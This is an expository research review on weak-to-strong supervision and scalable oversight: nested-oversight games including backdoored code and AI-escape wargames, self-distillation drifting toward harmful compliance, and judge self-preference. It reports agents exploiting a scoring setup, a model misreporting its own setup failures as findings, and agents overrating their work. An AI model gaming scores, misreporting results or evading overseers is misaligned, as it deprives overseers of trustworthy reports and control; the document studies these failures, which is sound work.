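A word earns a positive reward if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student did. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, with teachers that had learned from correct answers. In every pairing with a smaller teacher, the student's best score was higher than its teacher's. The 0.5B teacher scored 39.8%, and its 14B student peaked at 77.7%. With a teacher of its own size, the 14B model reached 87.3%, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) with the 0.5B teacher was about 0.8.

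That figure also overstates the method's effect, because the 14B student scored roughly 72% before the weak teacher was involved. The teacher added about 6 of the 15 points available, which is still an improvement and much better than the result from imitation. When Bao and colleagues first trained students for one pass on the 0.5B teacher's solutions, the students dropped to about the teacher's level and did not fully recover. The loss remaining at their later peak grew with the capability gap, from 6.6 points for the 3B student to 15.7 for the 7B and 19.4 for the 14B.

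Late in training, some students got worse while the teacher's scores for their work kept rising. The decline after the peak was clearest with the smallest teacher. A developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline. The same problem occurred with majority-vote rewards in repeated self-training.

The teacher's accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well its student would do. A partly trained 3B teacher scored 66.0%, and its 7B student peaked at 73.8%. A fully trained 1.5B teacher scored slightly lower, at 63.6%, but its student peaked at 77.5%. This is some evidence that what Li and Cai proved about linear models also holds for real language models.

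The student's condition before training matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026) tested models with few examples, noisy rewards and rewards that the models supplied themselves. Some models' training reward climbed slowly, and they improved on new problems for as long as it climbed. Others quickly reached a high reward but had memorised their examples. The best predictor of how a model would respond was whether its reasoning steps logically supported its answers before training. Llama 3.2 3B failed in all three settings, but succeeded in all three after the researchers trained it further on mathematical text and worked solutions. A developer might therefore get more from preparing the student than from narrowing the capability gap.

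Outside mathematics, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger alignment gains for a 7B model when the weak model was also 7B than when it was 1.5B. The larger weak model was presumably also a better supervisor, so the narrower gap may not have caused the difference.

Stronger reasoning models may also be harder for weaker ones to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave a weak model the beginning of a strong model's reasoning and checked whether it could then reach the correct answer. Across 12 open models, the most accurate and concise ones produced reasoning that helped the weak model least. A weak model's difficulty is only a stand-in for a person's, and short reasoning may leave out steps that a person could fill in. But if the pattern holds for people, supervisors who know less than the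 model would also get less help from its explanations.

### New kinds of question

Most of these tests trained and tested models on the same kind of examples. A reward model in use has to judge replies unlike any it trained on, especially as the assistant learns to write differently. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained students on weak preference labels from one dataset and scored them on others. Students could do well on the original dataset and still fail on the new ones. The paper has some evidence that this happens because training on weak labels can pull the strong model towards features specific to its training data and away from ones that carry over. The 10% PGR on reward modelling was measured on the same kind of data used for training, so it could be even lower on unfamiliar replies.

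Burns and colleagues found a related limit even when every label was correct. They trained models only on easy chess puzzles, as one might if people couldn't label harder ones. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about the same as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Reliable labels on easy questions therefore don't fully replace supervision on hard ones.

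### Climbing in small steps

One way to deal with a wide capability gap is bootstrapping, which splits it into smaller steps. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on. Under an old alignment proposal of this kind, people would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, and that model would help align its successor.

Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping on chess with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. With direct supervision, accuracy levelled off as the gap grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising, and the largest students gained most. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

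They expected this, because a wider gap had hurt the PGR only on chess. In general, taking two half-sized steps helps only if together they lose less than one full step. Suppose a full step preserves 40% of something the developer cares about. If each half-step preserves 80%, the two together preserve 64%, which is better than the full step. If each preserves 60%, the total is 36%, which is slightly worse. The break-even point is about 63% per half-step.

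On mathematics, Bao and colleagues tested five chains of intermediate models starting from the 0.5B teacher, and all five peaked at lower performance than direct training by that teacher.

| Final student | Through intermediate models | Directly from the 0.5B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| 7B | 70.0–71.3% | 72.7% |
| 14B | 76.8% | 77.7% |

The differences are small, and each result comes from a single run. But the direction was the same every time, including in three more chains with a modified reward. The intermediate 1.5B model scored 53.0%, compared with the original teacher's 39.8%, but taught the 3B student less. One explanation Bao and colleagues consider is that each stage passes on only some of what the first teacher learned from correct answers. The intermediate models were more accurate, but they had no new source of correct answers to replace what was lost.

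### How small losses add up

A chain can fail even when each link looks good. If every step preserves 95% of some property, ten steps preserve

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. The property might be the share of situations in which a model tells users about its own mistakes. A developer who compared each model only with the one before would see a drop of five points or less every time.

Much better methods only postpone the problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applies the same arithmetic to an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate. Its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. How worrying this is depends on the number of generations, which AI systems that build their successors could get through quickly.

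The calculation assumes that each step loses the same share and that nothing restores what earlier steps lost. Neither has to be true. If a check after each step restored a tenth of whatever was missing, about 75% would remain after ten steps, and the figure would eventually settle near 69%. If the check restored half, the figure would settle near 95%. But identifying what is missing requires a standard from outside the chain, and comparing each model with its predecessor can't provide one.

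Each student learns about the world separately in pretraining, so it has, to some extent, a standard for accuracy that doesn't depend on its supervisor. Pretraining provides no such standard for an arbitrary preference, such as liking poems about the sun. If one generation of models loses that preference, nothing would lead the next to recover it. Most human values are probably somewhere in between, since pretraining data contains a great deal about them but also about many competing values.

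Losses can also build up without a capability gap. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly learned from itself. In each round, the researchers trained the model to match the predictions it would have made with an extra, harmless cue in its prompt, and the trained model became the teacher for the next round. In both the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, the model began safe and learned only from its own safe outputs, yet it complied with more harmful requests as the rounds went on. Someone who inspected only the training text would presumably have found nothing wrong.

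### Oversight as a contest

A model might also work against its overseer, whereas the arithmetic so far covers only accidental loss. In April 2025, Engels and colleagues modelled this as a series of games between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. They gave each player an Elo rating for each game, and used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, as a rough measure of general ability.

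They then calculated the chance that nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. The figures below are for a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success in each game.

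| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The chances generally fall further as the final model gets stronger. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the others, but barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

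More steps help only if the game favours the overseer. The next table applies the Elo formula to a 400-point gap, assuming that both players' skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. In one column, the game is even between players of equal general ability. In the other, the overseer has a 600-point advantage, as it might if hiding a flaw were much harder than finding one.

| Steps | Even game | Overseer has a 600-point head start |
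|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 76% |
| 2 | 6% | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | Less than 0.1% | 68% |

In the even game, each extra step adds another contest that the overseer will probably lose. With the head start, two steps are better than one because each contest becomes safer, but by ten steps the small risks have added up. It therefore makes sense to look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer before building a long chain.

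It also matters who gains more from greater ability. In most of the debates, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters did not, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, because stronger attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked. They did not get better at hiding their flaws.

These percentages are not forecasts of how often real oversight will fail. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to work against their overseers, and a real model may have no such aim. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. But a model that did have this aim might be better at undermining oversight than one following instructions to do so.

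The product rule also assumes that the steps are independent. Two steps that each succeed 80% of the time will both succeed 64% of the time if they are independent, but up to 80% of the time if the same circumstances determine both outcomes. Dependence can also lower the chance of success. An overseer whose hidden flaw goes undetected at one step might deliberately approve the next model, which would make all later steps worthless.

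Even a successful chain may have to succeed again for every new system. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if each round of oversight carried the same chance p of permanent failure:

rounds until the chance of keeping control falls to half = ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

At p = 1%, that is about 69 rounds. Lowering p or running fewer rounds makes control last longer.

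## Whether methods developed on small models carry over to large ones

Researchers usually develop an alignment method on models small enough to train many times, then apply it to a larger one. A method can work at every size they test and still fail at the next size up, so they need separate evidence that it will work on larger models.

Part of the difficulty is that very different trends can look the same over a short range. Suppose researchers measure a method's error rate, in per cent, on models 1, 2, 4 and 8 times some starting size N. Two curves fit the results about equally well:

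curve A: error = 20 · N^(−0.25)

curve B: error = 6 + 14 · N^(−0.4)

| Relative size | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 6.4 |

Over the tested sizes, the curves differ by at most about 0.2 points, which noise would easily hide. At 10,000 times the starting size, curve B predicts more than three times as many errors as curve A, because B has a floor of 6% and A has none.

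Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, ran into this problem when predicting how well language models learn to predict text. Curves fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave good predictions up to 268 million, roughly one order of magnitude further. Beyond that, curves fitted to different samples of training runs diverged, mainly because each implied a different floor. When they compared two language model designs, their prediction of which would eventually perform better depended on whether they assumed both had the same floor.

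The effects of alignment methods are probably harder to extrapolate to larger models than text prediction is. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Researchers who change only a model's design can avoid this problem by relying on text prediction, since models that learn from the same text and predict it equally well tend to have similar abilities. This approach fails when the training data changes, and most alignment methods work by changing it.

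### Two differences from supervising superhuman models

Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiments differ from the problem they were meant to simulate. Both could make the results look better than they should.

First, future models may find human errors easier to imitate than the students in the experiments found their supervisors' errors. Those supervisors were small language models, and the students' pretraining had not taught them to predict the mistakes of small language models. But pretraining on the opinions of millions of people gives a model a lot of practice at predicting human mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in the experiments, but this trend might reverse with human supervisors.

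The other difference is that the student's pretraining text contains many correct human answers, and probably some of the test questions in one form or another, while superhuman knowledge may never have appeared in any text. A model might acquire such knowledge through reinforcement learning, and Burns and colleagues expect it to be harder to draw out. They call this problem pretraining leakage. Their image experiment avoided some of it, because the student had learned from pictures without labels. The student still beat its supervisor, but the categories were ones that people already knew.

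Later work supports the idea that pretraining matters this much. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used weak labels to train hundreds of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Only the later checkpoints outperformed their supervisors, and the change was fairly abrupt, so extrapolating from the early ones would not have predicted it.

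Their mathematical model suggests why. It describes a student learning one concept, whose position can be near the truth or far from it. Within a certain region around the truth, training on weak labels is guaranteed to pull the student closer as long as

distance from the truth > φ / μ

where φ limits the bias that the supervisor's labels add and μ measures the strength of the pull towards the truth. If φ is 0.1 and μ is 0.5, the guarantee runs out at a distance of 0.2. A student that starts at a random position, without pretraining, learns almost nothing in this model, even from correct labels. So pretraining has to put the student in the right region before weak labels can help. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise treats the process as drawing out features from pretraining, with a limit on accuracy that depends partly on the supervisor's errors.

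These theorems cover much simpler models than those developers use. But if their conclusions roughly hold for real models, weak labels might help little with a superhuman concept that a model has barely begun to learn in pretraining.

### A discovered method that did not transfer

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

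Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each with a different starting suggestion, and shared their findings and code. In five more days, the copies reached 0.97, for about $18,000. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test set. They also exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated.

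The researchers then applied two of the agents' best methods to new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The code result was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code, according to Anthropic. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgment, which was much weaker on code.

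For the test at production scale, Wen and colleagues chose another of the top methods, called EM Posterior. (Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective method, but its PGR on the chat task was 0.78.) It corrects the weak labels before the student learns from them:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one.
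2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, using clues such as its confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the student's preference with the supervisor's label, giving more weight to whichever seems more reliable on that example.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its new predictions to improve the corrections, and repeat.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the weak supervisor prefers the answer that calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin. Suppose also that it prefers such an answer 70% of the time when the answer really is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. If the student gives the cautious answer a 90% chance of being better, the odds in its favour become

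(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.7) ≈ 5.1

or about 84%, so the method overrules the supervisor. If the student starts at only 55%, the same calculation gives about 41%, and the supervisor's mistake survives.

Something like the second case seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's production data, the best version of the method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B. Letting the model reason first might have produced stronger preferences.

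This failure is only weak evidence that model size was the problem, since the data and the training system also changed. It does show that a high PGR on a pair of small models was not enough to predict success elsewhere. The researchers say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with.

### Fixes that still worked on larger models

A second study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had better results. It used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested each method with about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

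The agents could not train the models on text from a stronger model. About three quarters of their methods used the target model's own outputs as training data, so many of the fixes resemble self-supervised methods. But the agents chose among the methods using benchmarks that people had designed, and those benchmarks provided a lot of outside information.

For each problem, the researchers applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The improvement carried over in all ten cases. (Anthropic's pages also give 4.5, the ratio for deception alone.) The larger models also generally did better than their untrained versions in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

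This is encouraging, but a 4.7-fold increase in model size is small. If training data grows in proportion to model size, the larger model takes about 22 times as much pretraining compute, whereas the models in the experiments by Burns and colleagues spanned a factor of ten million in compute. The standard of success was also lower than in the April study, because a fix only had to improve on the untrained model, not come close to what correct labels would achieve.

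*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, describes an experiment in which agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in its data. The agents optimised for one benchmark instead of the usual three to five. Their best method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, meaning the model got worse on one of them. A method this specific to one test would be a poor candidate for a larger model, even if it scored well on that test.

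Chen and colleagues also tried working on a strong model directly. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and tested more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours. The best attempt closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Every attempt ran on the stronger model, so the researchers did not have to extrapolate from a smaller one. This approach works only while the audit can detect the failures that matter, and the researchers acknowledge that some are too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

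They also didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is a serious omission for anyone interested in stronger models, because developers make models stronger partly through further reinforcement learning.

### Good methods that fail on small models

Testing only on small models can also hide a method's benefits. The confidence loss, for example, helped most when the capability gap between supervisor and student was largest, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. A team that tested only the smaller students would probably have dropped it.

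EleutherAI's replication also tested several alternatives to the confidence loss. One rewarded the student for confident predictions without first converting those predictions to hard labels. Another trained it only on examples where its predictions were uncertain. Others used simple probes of the student's activations to find suspicious labels, then removed or replaced them. Only the confidence loss showed even weak signs of a consistent benefit. The probe methods sometimes beat ordinary training on one dataset but did badly on many others.

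EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already draw out nearly all of the student model's knowledge about these tasks. If so, more sophisticated methods could add little. But EleutherAI warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

Wen and colleagues make a similar point about their agents. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in a prompt mostly failed with the small models, which may have lacked the ability to use them. A search that keeps only methods that work on a 4-billion-parameter model could discard the best method for a much larger one.

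Poor tuning can have the same effect. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate. They saw a reliable trend when they tried 256 combinations of settings per model size, but not with 4 or 16. They studied pretraining, so the numbers may not apply to alignment. Still, a method that fails on a small model after a few attempts may only need better settings.

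### What a convincing extrapolation would need

Researchers would first need results from several sizes, far enough apart to show a trend. Lourie and colleagues compared model designs at three sizes, fitting a curve to the smaller two and checking it on the largest. Three sizes can be informative even without a curve. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same examples. All three had picked up unintended habits from the data, such as giving short replies in Malay and Indonesian, though the smallest model showed these habits most consistently.

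For weak-to-strong methods, the supervisor's size should vary too, to separate the effect of model size from that of the capability gap. At each size, the method should also be compared with ordinary training that has been tuned just as carefully.

The tests should include tasks that weren't used to develop the method. This matters more as automated researchers try more ideas, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high on average. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues chose among the leading methods using an unseen benchmark and tested the winner with a separate audit. The new tasks should also differ in what they require of the model, as code and chat did in the April study.

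A prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence than a trend found afterwards. For instance, before training a 70-billion-parameter student, researchers could publish a forecast that its PGR will be between 0.6 and 0.7. A result of 0.3 would then count clearly against their theory. Burns and colleagues did part of this by developing their methods without their largest model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicted how much the student improved. It covered 12 pairs of models, but the largest model had only 9 billion parameters, so any pattern would need testing again at wider gaps between supervisor and student.

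Finally, researchers should know why the method works, so that they can check whether the cause is still present in the next model. EM Posterior, for example, depends on the student having strong and mostly correct preferences before training. A developer could measure the strength of those preferences in a larger model without any correct labels. If they were weak, the method would probably not help much. Strong preferences would be less informative, because the model might be confidently wrong.

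An explanation based on small models' errors would also have to hold for human errors. Researchers could test this now by training student models on mistakes people really made on questions where experts know the answers. If larger students copied those mistakes more readily than they copied a small model's, the first of the two differences that Burns and colleagues described would be a serious obstacle.

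Even a good forecast eventually has to be checked. EleutherAI argues that someone has to verify that a model has generalised in the intended direction, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. In some fields that signal is available only later. For example, nobody may be able to judge a superhuman model's advice about a new drug combination when the model gives it. A clinical trial could settle that question a few years later, though no trial would settle what a patient ought to value.

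## Why a more competent model's judgment may deserve less trust

When people can't check a model's work, the obvious fallback is to ask the model itself. That ought to get safer as models improve, because a model that knows more pharmacology should be better at spotting a dangerous prescription, including one it wrote. An argument for the opposite conclusion has five premises:

1. Self-judgment removes only the errors that the judge notices.
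2. As models improve, the producer of an answer and its judge share more of the errors that remain.
3. People can independently check fewer of the verdicts.
4. Training reinforces whatever the verdicts reward.
5. A capable model can represent what its evaluators would approve of separately from what is true, and the coherence of its answers doesn't reveal which of the two it reports.

The argument doesn't depend on a model being deliberately deceptive, though deliberate deception would make every one of these problems worse. Even if all the premises are true, the stronger model could still be the better one to rely on, depending on what "less trust" means.

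### Three meanings of "less trustworthy"

Suppose a weak model and a strong one each answer 1,000 questions about drugs. Each model reviews its own answers and withdraws the ones it thinks are wrong, then people review the rest.

| Per 1,000 answers | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the model makes | 300 | 50 |
| Errors the model catches | 150 | 20 |
| Errors that reach people | 150 | 30 |
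| Errors people catch | 100 | 3 |
| Errors that pass | 50 | 27 |
| Share people catch of those that reach them | 67% | 10% |
| Total harm, if the strong model's errors each do twice the damage | 50 | 54 |

If "less trustworthy" means that more errors get through, the strong model is more trustworthy, since 27 pass instead of 50. The strong model makes only 50 errors, so even if nobody caught any of them, no more would pass than before.

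A second meaning is that people's checks have become a worse safeguard, now catching 10% of the errors that reach them instead of 67%. The number of errors people catch falls by 97%, from 100 to 3, while the number they miss falls by only 46%, to 27. A developer who assumed people still caught two thirds would infer from the three catches that only one or two errors had slipped through.

The third meaning is about harm. The strong model does more total harm if each of its passed errors is, on average, more than about 1.85 times as damaging as one of the weak model's (50 divided by 27). Its errors could be that much more damaging if people gave it more important work, or if errors that survive more scrutiny also go uncorrected for longer. The strong model could also do more total harm simply because people ask a good model more questions.

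The five premises mostly support the second meaning. Supporting the third also requires showing how people will use the stronger model, which depends on hospitals and companies as much as on AI.

### Errors that the judge doesn't notice

The first premise is close to a truism as a claim about filtering, but the unnoticed errors can be surprisingly basic. The research group Epoch AI had leading models try its own staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the limit on how much those models could write too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Rereading the results would not have helped unless the reader asked why so many answers were blank.

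One objection is that a model may miss an error while working and still catch it in a different role. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents that attempted real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements. The agents tended to overrate their own work, so the researchers added a separate critic agent, which opened the files, took screenshots, compared the work with the client's brief and sent it back for revision. This improved the results. Errors therefore count against self-judgment only if they survive the best check the model can make, and a quick "is this right?" may miss many that a proper review would catch.

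Another objection is that training can remove errors that no judge flagged. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models became more accurate than the labels they were trained on. The first premise is therefore false if it means that training on a model's verdicts can fix only the errors those verdicts identify. But this kind of improvement removes scattered errors, and it would not correct a consistent belief that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

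### How errors come to be shared

Training can raise the proportion of a model's errors that the judge shares, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the judge can recognise 60 of them. If training removes 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40, 46 errors remain, and the judge misses 40 of them. The judge used to miss 40% of the model's errors and now misses 87%. The model makes less than half as many errors as before, but the judge's approval is much less informative about the ones that remain.

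In self-supervised training the judge usually improves too, so it may later recognise some of the 40 errors. The proportion of shared errors then depends on whether the judge learns to recognise errors faster than training removes the ones it already recognises.

A developer could also bring in a different model as the judge, which helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, published in February 2025. They couldn't simply count how often models agree, because accurate models agree a lot by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For multiple-choice questions with *k* options:

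observed agreement = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

expected agreement = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here p₁(o) is the probability the first model gives to option *o*, and a₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option. The second part of the expected agreement covers cases where two unrelated models choose the same wrong option. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

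When two models each give the correct one of four options an average probability of 0.9, their expected agreement is about 0.813. If they actually agree 88% of the time, their similarity is 0.36. Two models at 0.6 have an expected agreement of 0.413, so if they agree 62% of the time, their similarity is 0.35. The first pair agrees far more often, but the two pairs are about equally similar after adjusting for accuracy. Because the measure uses probabilities, it also rates two models split 49–51 and 51–49 as nearly the same, although their top answers differ.

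Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two broad sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group, so that a company's reuse of its own data would not explain the result. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The pattern also held within individual subjects and was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

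This is the best direct evidence for the second premise, but the models are now generations old and the questions were all multiple-choice, so nobody knows whether the same holds for a page of medical advice. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the trend. But faulty answer keys could explain it. If a benchmark marks the wrong option as correct on 2% of its questions, those questions make up a small share of a weak model's recorded errors and a large share of a strong one's. Strong models would all choose the right answer to those questions, and the benchmark would count this as a shared error.

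However, Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors on the hardest questions tended to vary more randomly between attempts, and a second attempt or a second judge can catch random errors. Their study compared a model with itself, so both findings could be true. Strong models might share the mistakes they make consistently but give different wrong answers to questions that none of them can answer.

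When a model judges its own work, any false belief it consistently holds affects both the work and the judgment. The trend across developers isn't needed to show that these errors are shared, but it matters because it weakens the most natural remedy, which is to use another developer's model as the judge.

### Judges that favour similar work

In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 other models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

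Across all the pairs, judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Part of this is legitimate, since a good judge resembles a good model and should score it highly. The table shows the correlation between similarity and scores, controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged.

| Family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.60 (7B) | 0.42 (72B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.65 (8B) | 0.45 (70B) |
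| Gemma 2 | 0.65 (9B) | 0.65 (27B) |

Every judge shows the bias, but in two of the three families it is clearly weaker in the larger judge. The larger judges' scores also depended more on whether the answers were accurate. So the models' mistakes grew more alike with capability, but the judges' tendency to reward likeness seems to have shrunk.

A judge model can favour answers from similar models without identifying their source. Without an answer key, it has to rely on its own beliefs, so it tends to approve answers that match them, and similar models have similar beliefs.

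Self-preference is the narrower tendency to favour one's own output more than its quality deserves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* linked it to self-recognition. Fine-tuning a model to recognise its own writing better or worse changed how strongly it favoured that writing, and swapping the authorship labels reversed the preference for some models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lists rival explanations. A model's output may be better, or it may be more familiar to the model. The model may also prefer a certain style, whoever wrote the text, and write in that style for the same reason.

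Separating these explanations requires pairs of answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two other models score every answer out of 10 and treated answers within a quarter of a point as equal. They then counted how often each judge picked its own answer over an equal one, and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that excluded the judge's own answers. Among 20 models, greater capability was often unrelated to fairness, and sometimes the more capable models favoured themselves more. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models still overrated their own answers, and not necessarily by less than an ordinary model of the same size.

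The measurement by Yang, Hu and colleagues depends on how accurately it judges equality. The two scoring models' marks had a rank correlation of 0.66, and human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels 79.8% of the time on a deliberately difficult selection. If a strong judge saw a real difference that the scoring models had missed, the method would count that correct judgment as bias.

Newer, blunter evidence comes from Epoch AI, whose staff know what good work looks like on their own tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, so these were not close calls between two excellent pieces. The result doesn't show whether the cause was favouritism or shared error, in which a model that doesn't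 understand what makes the human version better both produces the worse version and prefers it. In either case, a developer relying on the model's verdict would be misled.

Self-preference isn't universal. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found little or none in four models that revised text to meet requirements anyone can check. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Every judge favoured itself to some degree, though GPT-4o did so relatively little, and models built on Qwen also mostly favoured one another. Perhaps self-preference matters most where the criteria are loose, because the judge then has to rely on its own preferences. The criteria are especially loose for questions about how to treat a patient with respect.

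The harm self-preference does to a self-supervised method depends on what the method compares. In self-rewarding training, the model writes both answers, so favouritism towards its own work largely cancels out. The model still prefers whichever answer is more typical of it, and rewarding that preference is a form of sharpening. The bias does more damage when the model compares its own answer with a person's correction or another model's objection, because those are the comparisons that could bring in outside information.

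### What people can still check

There are two reasons to expect people to check fewer verdicts, and the more obvious one is the weaker. A model can produce far more verdicts than people can read. But a random sample of 1,000 answers gives about the same precision whether it comes from 10,000 answers or 10 million, so people don't have to keep up with the volume to estimate an average error rate. (Rare failures are harder to find in a sample, however large the total.)

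The more serious reason is that each check gets harder. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the field had mostly not yet faced the difficult version of this problem, because people could still read and assess most of what models produced. In Wen and colleagues' blog-post task, people could have labelled every pair and still got many wrong.

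A developer might hope to check a judge carefully while people still can, then rely on it for later models. The Center for AI Safety tried this with its freelance projects, where people normally decide whether a client would accept an agent's work as at least as good as a professional's. The Center built an automated judge that opened the agent's work and the professional's in real applications and inspected them. It adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about as much work from four earlier models as people had, roughly 3%, then applied the judge to two newer models.

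| Model | People accepted | Judge accepted | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3× |

Even if the judge accepted everything that people accepted, about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects and about 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects that it passed were not good enough. The calibration data had shown no sign of this.

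The Center for AI Safety explains that inspecting the work properly takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed. The judge had to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to catch this.

The newer models' work may also have contained more near misses. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of hopeless work and 40% of near misses. If an older model's output is 95% hopeless and 2% near misses, the judge wrongly accepts about 2% of all the model's projects. If a newer model's output is 64% hopeless and 30% near misses, the judge wrongly accepts about 13%. The judge is equally skilled in both cases, but its approval of the newer model's work is much less trustworthy because the improved model produces more near misses, which the judge often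 accepts.

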